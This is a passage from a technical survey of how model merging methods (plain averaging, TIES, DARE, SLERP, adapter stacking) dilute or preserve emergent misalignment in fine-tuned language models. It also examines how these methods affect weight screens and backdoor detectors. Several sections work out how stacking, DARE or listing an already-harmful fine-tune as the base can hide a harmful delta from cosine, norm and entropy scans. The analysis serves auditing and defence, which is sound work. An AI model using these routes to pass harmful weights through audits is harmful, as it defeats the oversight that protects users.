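When averaged with a benign partner, the misaligned models generally kept more of their narrow harm than of their broad misalignment, and this gap at first widened as the partner's share (λ) grew. In the Qwen medical model, the gap was 8 percentage points at λ = 0.1. By λ = 0.4, the model kept 37% of its narrow harm and 10% of its broad misalignment. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the gap was statistically significant in 22 of 28 settings and significantly reversed in none. The other six were mostly at λ = 0.1, where both behaviours had faded little, or at high λ, where both had nearly vanished.

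With the invented rates from earlier, 20% for broad misalignment and 60% for bad medical answers, a merge at λ = 0.4 would reduce broad misalignment to 2%. A tester who collected 100 answers to general questions would see no misaligned answers about 13% of the time, and would otherwise see about two and perhaps dismiss them. Yet about 22% of medical answers would still be bad. Zhou and Rodolà also conclude that such a merge looks safer than it is.

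Several checks support the ordering. Repeating the experiment on the Llama models with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as partners raised the total to 44 significant settings out of 56, still without a reversal. Moving the judge's cut-offs for alignment and coherence left between 19 and 22 significant settings out of the original 28. A second judge model from another developer agreed with the first on 621 answers with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One human annotator agreed with the first judge on 90% of 62 answers.

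It is less clear why narrow harm should last longer. Averaging multiplies the whole harmful delta by one factor, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Zhou and Rodolà argue that the delta encodes the narrow behaviour more redundantly, and they support this with tests that delete parts of the delta. They also conclude that changing the delta's direction destroys the behaviour. But narrow harm also lasted longer when they only scaled the delta down, without merging in another model that could change its direction. The reduction in scale must therefore account for at least some of the gap.

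Part of the gap could also come from how retention is calculated. Narrow harm probably starts at a higher rate than broad misalignment, and the same reduction in odds removes a smaller proportion of a high rate. Suppose that dilution divides the odds of either kind of bad answer by six. A narrow rate of 60% has odds of 1.5, which fall to 0.25, or a rate of 20%. A broad rate of 20% has odds of 0.25, which fall to about 0.042, or a rate of 4%. Retention is then 33% for narrow harm and 20% for broad misalignment, although dilution reduced the odds of both by the same factor. Changing the judge's cut-offs doesn't settle whether this explains part of the gap. The answer matters for theories of how models store misalignment, but a patient faces the higher rate of narrow harm either way.

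The questions are a more practical limitation. The medical set adapts the general questions to a medical setting, so it tests how a model talks to, for example, a bored person in a hospital more than whether it gets a drug dose right. Questions closer to the training data might reveal more lasting harm, but no one has tried them on these merges. Zhou and Rodolà wrote the financial set themselves because the adapters came without one, and they suggest treating the medical results as the main evidence. Rao and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, which is a further reason not to generalise from four adapters.

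### When one delta is much larger than the other

Rescaling the partner made the experiments comparable, but ordinary users don't do it, so Zhou and Rodolà ran some merges without rescaling. With a mathematics adapter, the gap between broad and narrow retention was significant at all five mixing weights. With a retrieval adapter that strongly aligned the model, a 10% share of that adapter was enough to remove both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm.

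Size is a likely reason, because a retrieval adapter with a matched norm had left enough of both behaviours to measure. If the partner's delta is r times as long as the harmful one, the cosine becomes

cos(ΔW(λ), d) = (1 − λ) / √((1 − λ)² + λ²r²)

At λ = 0.1 and r = 9, this is 0.71, the same as for an equal merge of two matched deltas. The mixing weight in a model card can therefore be very misleading unless the sizes of the deltas are also known. In this case, the file would still contain 90% of the harmful delta, with a much larger delta overriding it.

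Whether such harm could return is an open question. Nadaf tried three ways of editing misalignment out of a model's weights after training, and all of them left the underlying disposition in place. None of those edits was a merge, so the result is only a reason to test a merged model again after any further fine-tuning.

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, which leave some parts of a model unchanged, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors. Many merges on Hugging Face instead average every weight. The closest evidence for those comes from Choudhary and colleagues, who merged two full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B. One, trained to grade how harmful a medical prompt was, refused 0.8% of adversarial harmful requests. The other, trained to refuse such requests, refused 88.0%. Their equal average refused 81.1%, but its grading accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 77.0% for the model trained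 to grade.

The refusal delta was four to five times as long as the grading delta in every layer. With r = 4.5 and equal mixing weights, the formula gives the merged delta a cosine of about 0.98 with the refusal delta and 0.22 with the grading delta, so the merged delta comes almost entirely from the refusal model.

The difference in size doesn't fully explain the result. Choudhary and colleagues trained a second refusal model on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, which made its largest weight changes far rarer. The new refusal model alone refused 77.0% of the requests. The equal average still refused 58.8% and graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Refusing is a simpler behaviour than sorting prompts into four levels, so it may survive averaging better.

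The grading model was not misaligned, however. It had learned to answer with a grade, so its low refusal rate was to be expected, and merging restored refusals without overcoming any tendency to harm. The study also covers only one pair of fine-tunes of one very small model, but it shows that the size of a delta matters in full-weight merges. By the same formula, a misaligned model with a large delta could dominate a merge in which it has a small share, though no experiment has tested this with emergent misalignment.

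### Merging a model back towards its base

A user can also average a fine-tune with the model it came from. The partner's delta e is then zero, so the merged delta is (1 − λ)d. Its cosine with d is 1, so a weight screen based only on the delta's direction or shape would give the same result for the original fine-tune and for a merge that is 95% base model.

Averaging a fine-tuned model with the original can restore safety lost in fine-tuning, with little loss of task performance. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary conversations between patients and doctors. The model's rate of compliance with a set of 330 harmful requests rose from 1.2% to 38.9%. Averaging it with the original lowered the rate to 4.1%, while the medical score stayed at 0.57, above the original model's 0.52. Averaging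 also lowered compliance from 14.8% to 6.4% for a model trained on reasoning and from 11.7% to 4.3% for one trained on code. They chose each mixing weight for task performance, and the best share for the original model was usually between 0.4 and 0.5.

These merges preserved the skill that the training had targeted and mostly removed an unintended side effect. Zhou and Rodolà saw the same pattern, but the skill in their case was giving bad advice. A model trained on bad medical advice and then merged using Farn and colleagues' method would probably behave well on general questions but keep much of the bad advice. Farn and colleagues trained only on harmless data and left contaminated data for later work. The most direct evidence for misaligned models is still Zhou and Rodolà's test of scaling an adapter down, which amounts to merging the adapted model back into its base.

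The effect of merging on safety depends on the base model. Farn and colleagues merged back to a model that already had safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions, which had no such training, to make them less overconfident. They tested safety with ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. Giving the pretrained model a 10% share of the merge cut the safety score of Gemma-3-12B from 86.4 to 58.2 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 82.8 to 58.1. The same share lowered the Gemma model's score on an instruction-following test by less than one point.

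The sharp drop may overstate the damage. The Gemma score was 43.2 for the pretrained model and 43.2 or 43.3 for every merge up to an equal mix. Such a flat score suggests that the models gave nearly the same answer to every item, so the drop may reflect a change in how they answered rather than a steady increase in toxicity. Scores for hazardous knowledge changed by only a few points across all the merges. Hu and colleagues argue that a merge of this kind is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. Their results mostly support this, although every Qwen merge scored one to three points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen.

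### Whether one unsafe model spoils a merge

Merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to Choudhary and colleagues' summary of a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues. That claim still stands, but the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", does not hold for emergent misalignment. Merging in an equal share of a benign adapter reduced emergent misalignment to about 1% of its original level.

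Averaging tends to remove behaviour that only one parent has, whether good or bad. Emergent misalignment fades when the partner is benign, but the effects of safety training can also fade if the partner had none, as in Hu and colleagues' merges. An unsafe model can therefore damage a merge by weakening the refusals the other models learned, even if it doesn't pass on its own misalignment. A test for emergent misalignment would not detect the weakened refusals, because it contains no harmful requests.

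Damage of this kind can be hard to spot. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives examples in which a plain merge of a safety-tuned model and a more generally useful one answered harmful prompts with borderline text that toxicity thresholds did not catch. The merged model also refused some harmless prompts about basic medical triage and how to speed up code. These selected examples are little evidence of how often this happens, but they fit Song and Zheng's warning that a merged model may be safe in one area of ability and unsafe in another.

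Testing each parent model separately isn't enough to establish how the merge will behave. If every parent tests clean, the merge is unlikely to inherit misalignment, but the tests don't show how much of the parents' safety training it has kept. If one parent tests badly, the merge could be anything from harmless to almost as misaligned as that parent, depending on the other models and the sizes of their deltas. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one parent describes the merge only if the other parents share the behaviour being tested, and someone combining adapters from strangers can't assume that they do.

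## TIES, DARE and other merge rules

Arcee's *mergekit* offers about 15 merge rules, including plain averaging. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), the paper describing the toolkit, reports that people had already used it to merge thousands of models. TIES and DARE, two of the best-known rules, delete part of each delta before merging. The mixing weight alone therefore no longer determines how much of a harmful delta remains, and a scan of the merged weights can give a very different result from a scan of a plain average.

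### How TIES combines two deltas

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES to stop fine-tunes from cancelling each other's changes when they are merged. If one fine-tune raises a weight and another lowers it, the average change may be close to zero, so the merged model largely loses both changes.

TIES first trims each delta, keeping the entries with the largest magnitudes (20% in the default recipe) and setting the rest to zero. For each position, it then adds up the trimmed values across the deltas and takes the sign of the total as the elected sign. It averages only the nonzero values with that sign, multiplies the result by a scaling factor (1 in the default recipe), and adds it to the base weights.

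Take two deltas with four entries each, a = (0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.05) and b = (−0.3, 0.8, 0.1, −0.6), and keep the larger half of each:

| Entry | a | b | a, trimmed | b, trimmed | Elected sign | TIES | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | + | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | + | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | − | −0.6 | −0.275 |

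In the second entry, TIES keeps b's value and drops a's because 0.8 is larger than 0.5. With only two models, it always keeps the value with the larger magnitude when the signs conflict. *SimMerge* (2026) defines its version of TIES this way but trims with a fixed threshold instead of a percentage, so two merges labeled TIES may have used different arithmetic.

If a is the harmful delta, the TIES result has a cosine of 0.26 with it, compared with 0.51 for the plain mean. The norm of the TIES result is 1.35, compared with 1.11 for a and 0.50 for the plain mean. This merge would therefore show a weaker match than a plain average in a screen that compares it with a known harmful delta, but a larger change in a screen that measures norms.

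The example exaggerates the difference because a and b point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.57. Deltas from different tasks are usually closer to orthogonal. For two orthogonal deltas of equal norm whose entries follow a bell curve, keeping the top 20% gives a merged delta with a cosine of about 0.55 with either parent, compared with 0.71 for the plain mean. Its norm is about 1.09 times a parent's, compared with 0.71 times for the plain mean.

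The relative size of the deltas matters as much as the merge rule. If every entry of a were twice as large, TIES would choose a's sign for the second entry, and the result would be (1.8, −1, 0, −0.6). Its cosine with a would be 0.88, the same as for the plain mean of the two deltas.

### How DARE thins out a delta

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"). DARE sets each entry of a delta to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, it might turn the delta a above into (1.8, 0, 0.8, 0).

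Let dᵢ be one entry of the delta and d̂ᵢ its value after DARE. The expected value does not change:

E[d̂ᵢ] = (1 − p) · dᵢ/(1 − p) + p · 0 = dᵢ

The expected square does change:

E[d̂ᵢ²] = (1 − p) · dᵢ²/(1 − p)² = dᵢ²/(1 − p)

Summing the squared entries gives E‖d̂‖² = ‖d‖²/(1 − p), so the norm grows by a factor of about 1/√(1 − p). The expected projection onto the original delta stays the same, so the cosine with the original falls to about √(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the norm is about 3.2 times as large and the cosine is about 0.32. A real delta has millions of entries, so chance makes little difference to either figure.

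A model can still work with such a distorted delta because most of the distortion cancels out in its activations. DARE produces the original delta plus random noise, and at p = 0.9 the noise has three times the norm of the delta. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this noise is spread over 4,096 input directions, while a rank-32 adapter responds to only 32. If the adapter's delta has a norm of 1 and equal singular values, it adds a vector of length 0.18 for an activation of length 1 in its directions. The noise adds a vector of length about 0.05 for the same activation.

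Yu and colleagues tested DARE on WizardMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics. When they deleted 90% of the delta's entries and rescaled the rest, the model's activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the original fine-tune. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.85 when they deleted half of the entries and 0.68 when they deleted 90%. DARE should therefore affect a scan of activations far less than a scan of weights, although they tested a model fine-tuned for mathematics, not a misaligned one.

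Larger models tolerated more deletion. The 70-billion-weight version of WizardMath still performed well at p = 0.99, but the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed. DARE also fails when the delta's entries are large. Yu and colleagues measured a coding model's delta from Llama 2 instead of from its real parent, Code Llama. Deleting only 10% of that delta's entries reduced the model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. A user who names the wrong base in a DARE merge will probably get a broken model rather than a subtly harmful one.

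*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes part of the explanation for why DARE works. It argues that deleting entries at random is sufficient but not necessary, because the deletion only has to be random with respect to the product of each entry and the loss gradient. This product measures how strongly the entry affects the model's errors. The dispute matters here because a rule that happened to remove the entries most important to one behaviour could weaken that behaviour without changing the delta's overall size much.

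### What DARE does to norm and spectral scans

DARE can make a harmless fine-tune look suspicious. At a drop rate of p = 0.9, it makes the norm of the delta 3.2 times as large, which could trigger a screen for large deltas. It also multiplies kurtosis, which separated backdoored adapters from clean ones well in some model families, by ten. The average fourth power of the entries grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p)³ and the square of their average square by 1/(1 − p)², so kurtosis grows by 1/(1 − p). A threshold chosen on ordinary adapters would therefore not work for one processed with DARE.

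The effect of noise on spectral measures depends on the adapter's singular values. In the rank-32 example, each of these is about 0.18. If the noise is spread evenly over the matrix, the largest singular value of the noise is about 0.09, so the adapter's components still stand out and their singular vectors stay close to the originals. An adapter with a few strong components and many weak ones would lose the weak ones in the noise.

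The noise adds thousands of small components, which would raise entropy from 3.5, the maximum for rank 32, to about 8.1, close to the maximum of 8.3 for the whole matrix. After DARE, the top singular vectors could still identify a fine-tune even though its norm, kurtosis and entropy have all become misleading. These figures come from random-matrix arithmetic, and no known study has measured them on misaligned models.

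DARE can also hide a harmful delta from a screen that compares a merged model's delta with a known harmful one. If both parents go through DARE before a plain average, the cosine from the earlier formula is multiplied by √(1 − p). For an equal merge of two orthogonal deltas, the cosine with the harmful delta is 0.71 without DARE and 0.22 with DARE at p = 0.9. A screen could use a lower cutoff, because 0.22 is still far above chance for a matrix with millions of entries, but it would then also flag more plain merges in which the harmful delta is too diluted to affect general answers.

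Many users choose milder settings. In Arcee's *mergekit*, users set the density, which is the share of entries to keep, or 1 − p. Merge Crew, a group that shares merge recipes on Hugging Face, uses a density of 0.53 for one Norwegian language model. At that density, DARE makes the delta's norm about 1.4 times as large, and the new delta has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the original.

The deletions can be detected because a merged weight exactly equals the base model's wherever both parents' entries are zero. At p = 0.9, this would be true of about 81% of the weights in a two-way merge. A screen could use that share to estimate p and correct its thresholds, provided nobody has quantized the file. The estimate would need some care, because ordinary fine-tuning can also leave weights unchanged when the change is too small for 16-bit storage.

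### The rules compared on misaligned models

Zhou and Rodolà applied five merge rules to the same models, varying the mixing weight λ. The table gives the percentage of broad misalignment that remained, followed by the percentage of narrow harm. Magnitude pruning trims small entries as TIES does but skips the sign election. DARE-TIES replaces TIES's trimming with DARE's random deletion.

| Rule | Qwen, λ = 0.1 | Qwen, λ = 0.25 | Qwen, λ = 0.4 | Llama, λ = 0.1 | Llama, λ = 0.25 | Llama, λ = 0.4 |
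|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85 / 85 | 36 / 57 | 5 / 28 | 63 / 82 | 25 / 53 | 7 / 12 |
| DARE | 86 / 85 | 50 / 66 | 7 / 33 | 71 / 87 | 38 / 60 | 9 / 17 |
| Magnitude pruning | 76 / 82 | 37 / 57 | 5 / 20 | 70 / 87 | 20 / 41 | 2 / 11 |
| TIES | 48 / 66 | 19 / 44 | 1 / 9 | 39 / 65 | 20 / 29 | 0 / 4 |
| DARE-TIES | 55 / 73 | 25 / 48 | 2 / 18 | 37 / 73 | 15 / 36 | 5 / 5 |

These figures come from smaller samples than the main dilution experiment and are comparable only with each other. At λ = 0.1 on Qwen, TIES and the plain average differ by 37 percentage points. On both base models and at all five mixing weights up to 0.4, the plain average and DARE kept more of both behaviours than either version of TIES. At λ = 0.5, almost none of either behaviour remained under any rule.

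Zhou and Rodolà describe the TIES rules as more destructive overall and somewhat more selective against broad misalignment. The selectivity seems slight among merges that kept the same amount of narrow harm. On Qwen, TIES at λ = 0.1 and DARE at λ = 0.25 each kept 66% of narrow harm, while TIES kept 48% of broad misalignment and DARE kept 50%. TIES acts much like a plain merge with a larger share for the partner, so a listed share of 10% can understate how much the merge changed the model.

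The way TIES averages probably explains this better than trimming alone, since magnitude pruning kept 76% and 82% in the same setting. Suppose only the partner's entry survives trimming. If the software computes a weighted average over the models that agree, it divides the partner's contribution by the partner's own weight (0.1b/0.1 = b), so the entry is added at full size despite the partner's 10% share. This explanation is a guess, because Zhou and Rodolà did not test the steps of TIES separately.

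Losing sign elections at large entries may also damage a harmful delta, because it ends up with the wrong sign there. Yadav and colleagues flipped the signs of entries in small fine-tunes for 11 language tasks. Performance fell steadily as they flipped more of the largest 20% or 30% of entries, while flipping the remaining entries had little effect.

TIES can also damage ordinary skills, such as mathematics. Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, both with 13 billion weights. Adding the two scaled deltas gave a score of 66.3 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but TIES gave 15.8, and TIES after DARE gave 36.2. Instruction-following scores stayed between 67 and 69 throughout. When the parents were a mathematics model and a coding model, TIES barely changed the mathematics score, so the harm to one parent's skill depends on which models are merged.

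Zhou and Rodolà's matched norms probably made the sign elections fairly even. In an ordinary merge, a misaligned model with a much larger delta would determine the sign in most conflicts, and TIES might then suppress the harmless model instead. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat TIES as a way to clean up a suspicious model.

### Which entries carry the behaviour

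If small entries carried the misalignment, any rule that trims them would remove it. Zhou and Rodolà tested this without a merge partner by keeping only part of a misaligned adapter's delta, either the largest entries or the same number chosen at random. The table again gives the percentages of broad misalignment and narrow harm that remained.

| Entries kept | Qwen, largest | Qwen, random | Llama, largest | Llama, random |
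|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82 / 94 | 48 / 67 | 115 / 105 | 36 / 59 |
| 50% | 88 / 94 | 1 / 7 | 87 / 99 | 1 / 6 |
| 25% | 74 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 57 / 80 | 0 / 1 |

On Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved 74% of broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved none. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the behaviour lies in the large weights. DARE also deletes entries at random but has a mild effect, which seems to contradict the total loss seen with the random quarter.

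A difference in rescaling probably explains the contradiction. Zhou and Rodolà mention no rescaling in the random test, and the results look like those of an unrescaled delta. Without rescaling, keeping a random 75% or 50% of the entries multiplies the expected delta by 0.75 or 0.5, as averaging does at λ = 0.25 or 0.5. In their separate dilution experiment on the Qwen medical model, a benign partner at those weights left 51% and 1% of broad misalignment, while random deletion left 48% and 1%. If they had rescaled the surviving entries, the test would have been DARE itself, and a fall to 1% at p = 0.5 would be hard to reconcile with DARE's mild effect in the rule comparison.

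The test therefore gives only limited support to the idea that large entries are special, because its two halves leave very different amounts of the harmful delta. If the entries are normally distributed, keeping the largest 25% preserves about 72% of the delta's squared norm and the same share of its projection on the original, while keeping a random 25% preserves only about 25% of each. A fairer comparison would rescale the random entries to restore the projection, and DARE's results suggest that much of the behaviour would then survive without most of the large entries. How much would survive is uncertain, because Zhou and Rodolà do not give the drop rate they used for DARE.

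A result from Yu and colleagues also fits this account. They deleted the smallest 70% of the delta entries in a 7-billion-weight mathematics model and got a GSM8K score of 46.7. When they also rescaled the remaining entries as DARE does, the score fell to 0.4. Under the bell-curve assumption, the largest 30% of entries hold about 78% of the squared norm, so dividing them by 0.3 makes the projection about 2.6 times too large. This overshoot explains the drop, whereas rescaling after random deletion helps because it restores the delta's original strength.

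Zhou and Rodolà again used random deletion to investigate why narrow harm outlasts broad misalignment. They kept random subsets of entries at five densities, with three random seeds for each. Narrow harm was retained more than broad misalignment in all 30 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. With 60% of entries kept, about 30% of narrow harm remained in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while broad misalignment never exceeded about 10%.

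Their claim about redundancy is based on this test. If they did not rescale here either, removing entries also weakened the delta overall, and the test cannot separate the two effects. Repeating it with rescaling would show whether narrow harm is encoded more redundantly.

The pruning results also apply to an ordinary kind of merge, in which a user runs TIES on a single fine-tune and its base. There are no competing signs in this case, so the rule only trims and scales, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) explains for *mergekit*. A misaligned adapter merged this way at a density of 0.25 and full weight would have three quarters of its delta set to zero but would still give most of its bad answers.

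### SLERP and combined rules

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. In Arcee's documentation, a setting of t = 0 returns the first model and t = 1 the second. If Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, the result is

[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] W₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] W₂

Fine-tunes of one base have almost identical weights, so Ω is close to zero and the two coefficients are almost exactly 1 − t and t. SLERP on whole models is therefore nearly an ordinary weighted average, and the dilution results should also apply to it.

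SLERP gives a different result when applied to the deltas themselves, which Arcee lists as possible with a variant called NuSLERP. For orthogonal deltas of equal norm, the halfway point keeps 71% of each delta, compared with 50% in a plain average, while the cosine with the harmful delta is the same in both. More of the misalignment would probably survive, though no published test has measured this.

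Other rules combine or modify these steps. Unlike DARE, DELLA takes the size of entries into account when deleting them. Model Breadcrumbs removes both the smallest and the largest entries. The largest entries hold most of a delta's squared norm, so removing them might weaken misalignment more than ordinary trimming does. The passthrough rule copies whole layers from different models and can stack them into a deeper model, so a screen has to match each layer with the right base layer before it can compute a delta.

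A *mergekit* recipe can also set different weights and densities for different layers or types of matrix, and a later merge can use the output of an earlier one, so no single λ or p describes the resulting model. Testers can't rank these models by internal measurements alone, because *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) found only weak rank correlations between merged models' behavior and measurements of their internals.

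## Stacked adapters and effects that appear only in combination

Averaging weakens every delta in a merge, but a user can stack adapters without weakening them. If a user adds three adapters at full strength and one is misaligned, the model gets that adapter's entire delta. Misalignment checks may still flag the combined weights less often than they would flag the model with only the misaligned adapter.

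### Three ways to stack adapters

Users can keep several adapters active together at run time, merge them into the base model one after another, or combine them into one new adapter file.

At run time, the software does not change the base weights. For an input x, each layer computes W₀x and adds w₁B₁A₁x, w₂B₂A₂x and so on. Users can switch adapters on and off between requests.

The set of active adapters can change within one request. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a documentation page for the PEFT adapter library, describes a variant called Activated LoRA, which switches an adapter on only after a particular sequence of tokens appears in the input. If the inputs in a misalignment test lack that sequence, the test measures the model without the adapter.

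Folding an adapter adds its product BA to the base weights and saves the result as an ordinary model. If developers trained both adapters on W₀, the folding order makes no difference, because W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ is the same sum in either order. This total also equals the run-time sum, apart from rounding.

PEFT can also combine several adapters into one new adapter, using a method the user chooses. Some of these methods don't produce the sum of the original deltas.

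### Exact sums and cross terms

Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* explains three basic methods, called cat, linear and svd. The cat method places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of each other. Multiplying the two gives the exact weighted sum:

[w₁B₁  w₂B₂] · [A₁ ; A₂] = w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

Combining adapters with `cat` adds their ranks, so two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter. Given the original ranks, a screen can split the combined adapter again, because the first 16 columns of B and the first 16 rows of A still belong to the first adapter. Hugging Face recommends trying `cat` first.

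The linear method adds the B matrices together and the A matrices together before multiplying them. With both weights at 1, the result is

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products are cross terms, which neither adapter learned in training. B₁A₂ responds to the same inputs as the second adapter but adds the first adapter's outputs. If the first adapter gives bad medical advice and the second writes database queries, B₁A₂ could bring some of the medical adapter's changes into database work. It might equally just add noise, and nobody appears to have tested this on misaligned adapters.

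The size of the cross terms depends partly on how an adapter's scale is split between its A and B matrices. Multiplying B₁ by 10 and dividing A₁ by 10 leaves the first adapter's behaviour unchanged but makes B₁A₂ ten times as large and B₂A₁ a tenth as large. Two versions of an adapter can therefore behave identically on their own but produce different merged models.

The same weights can also have different effects in different software. The linear rule in AdapterHub, another adapter library, multiplies both A and B by the weight λ, which scales each original product by λ² (*Merging Adapters*). By default, AdapterHub also rescales the weights to sum to one. Two adapters requested at weight 1 would then each get λ = 0.5, which leaves a quarter of each original delta plus the cross terms. Two adapters listed "at weight 1" in a model card could therefore form a full-strength stack or a much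 weaker one.

The svd method adds the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ correctly, then keeps only the largest components of the sum's singular value decomposition. By default it keeps as many components as the highest rank among the original adapters. The sum of two rank-16 adapters can have 32 components, in which case the default would discard half. An adapter disappears completely if its singular values are all smaller than the other's and the two deltas don't overlap. This could remove a small harmful adapter, or a small one added for safety.

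| Method | Combined delta | Highest rank from two rank-16 adapters | What a screen can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active together at run time | Exact sum | 32 | Each adapter separately |
| Folded into the base | Exact sum, apart from rounding | 32 | The total only |
| One file, cat | Exact sum | 32 | Both adapters, side by side |
| One file, linear | Sum plus cross terms | 16 | The mixture only |
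| One file, svd | Sum without its smallest pieces | 16 by default | The mixture only |

### Why a cosine cannot tell a stack from an average

Suppose that a misaligned adapter has a delta d₁ of norm 1, and a user stacks it with harmless adapters to make n in total. Suppose also that all the deltas have a norm of 1 and are orthogonal. At unit weights the stack is S = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, and

⟨S, d₁⟩ = 1,  ‖S‖ = √n,  cos(S, d₁) = 1/√n

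The harmful delta d₁ keeps its full projection in the sum S however many adapters the user adds. An equal average of the same n adapters is S/n, which has the same direction as S and so the same cosine with d₁, but its projection on d₁ is only 1/n as large.

| Adapters | Cosine with d₁, stack or average | Projection, stack | Projection, average | Norm, stack | Norm, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
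| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.13 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

Zhou and Rodolà found that an equal merge with a benign adapter left only about 1% of broad misalignment. A unit-weight stack of the same two adapters would have the same cosine with the harmful delta, 0.71, but contain twice as much of that delta, so a screener who had learned to treat this cosine as fairly safe would be wrong about the stack.

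Measuring the projection avoids this mistake. The norm also distinguishes a stack from an average, but not a harmful stack from a harmless one. Four harmless adapters of equal size would have a combined norm of 2, which might exceed a threshold set on single adapters.

Even with a full projection, a model may not fully misbehave, because another adapter can override the harmful one. In one of Zhou and Rodolà's merges, a strongly aligned retrieval adapter did this.

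Real adapters also differ in size, so giving each a weight of 1 does not make their contributions equal. PEFT multiplies BA by a scaling factor, normally a setting called alpha divided by the rank. Rank-stabilized LoRA divides alpha by the square root of the rank instead. When alpha and rank are both 16, the factor is 1 in standard LoRA and 4 in rank-stabilized LoRA. Screening A and B without this factor can misidentify which adapter contributes most to a stack.

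### How stacking hides a concentrated delta

Stacking also changes how a delta's squared norm is distributed across its singular values. An example is a stack of two rank-one adapters, Δ₁ = u₁v₁ᵀ and Δ₂ = u₂v₂ᵀ, where all four vectors have unit length, u₁ is orthogonal to u₂, and v₁ is orthogonal to v₂. Each adapter has one nonzero singular value, equal to 1. That value accounts for all of the adapter's squared norm, so the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0.

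The sum Δ₁ + Δ₂ has two singular values of 1. The largest now accounts for 1²/(1² + 1²) = 0.5 of the squared norm, and the entropy is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The misaligned adapter is still there in full, but its delta no longer looks concentrated.

The same thing happens at higher ranks. The rank-4 adapter from earlier, with singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, has a top share of 0.7 when shares are computed from singular values rather than their squares. Stacking it with an orthogonal adapter whose four singular values are all 2.5 halves the top share to 0.35 and raises the entropy from 0.94 to 1.86, a higher entropy than any single rank-4 adapter can have.

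Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their backdoor detector on single rank-16 adapters, where poisoned adapters tended to have a larger top share and lower entropy than clean ones. Stacking a poisoned adapter with a harmless one moves both statistics towards the values of clean adapters. The detector could also misclassify a harmless stack, because the stack's entropy may be higher than that of any adapter used for training. These effects follow from the definitions of the statistics, but no known study has run the detector on stacks. Nor has anyone shown that emergent misalignment produces a concentrated delta.

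The singular vectors don't always reveal the original adapters either. When two singular values are equal, the decomposition isn't unique, and software may return mixtures of u₁ and u₂. Inspecting each adapter before combining them avoids the problem, but someone who has only the folded model can't do this.

The linear method, by contrast, combines the same two rank-one adapters into (u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which still has rank one, a top share of 1 and an entropy of 0. Its norm is 2, and its cosine with either original delta is 0.5, compared with 0.71 for the exact sum. Comparing the combined delta with a known harmful one would therefore show a weaker match, but measuring its concentration would show no change.

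### When the listed base model is already a fine-tune

An adapter's configuration file lists the base model it belongs to, and a screen will usually subtract that model's weights. Suppose someone folds a harmful delta Δ₁ into W₀ and uploads the result as an ordinary model, M = W₀ + Δ₁. A second developer trains a harmless adapter on M and correctly lists M as its base. Subtracting M from the complete model gives

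(M + B₂A₂) − M = B₂A₂

Every weight signature then describes only the harmless adapter, although the complete model contains all of Δ₁. Measuring the shift in activations relative to M also misses Δ₁, because M is already misaligned and the new adapter barely changes its activations.

Developers have ordinary reasons to build models this way. For MiCA, a method for teaching a model about a new domain, Hugging Face advises users to merge the adapter into the base model and start later instruction tuning from the merged model. Anyone who trains another adapter on that merged model would list it as the base, and the earlier MiCA adapter would be easy to miss.

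Subtracting W₀ makes Δ₁ visible again, but an earlier reference isn't always better. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is itself a fine-tune of a pretrained model. Subtracting the pretrained weights would include all of Alibaba's instruction tuning in the delta, which could hide a small harmful adapter. The best reference is the most recent ancestor that the screener has good reason to trust.

### Whether a combination can do what its parts cannot

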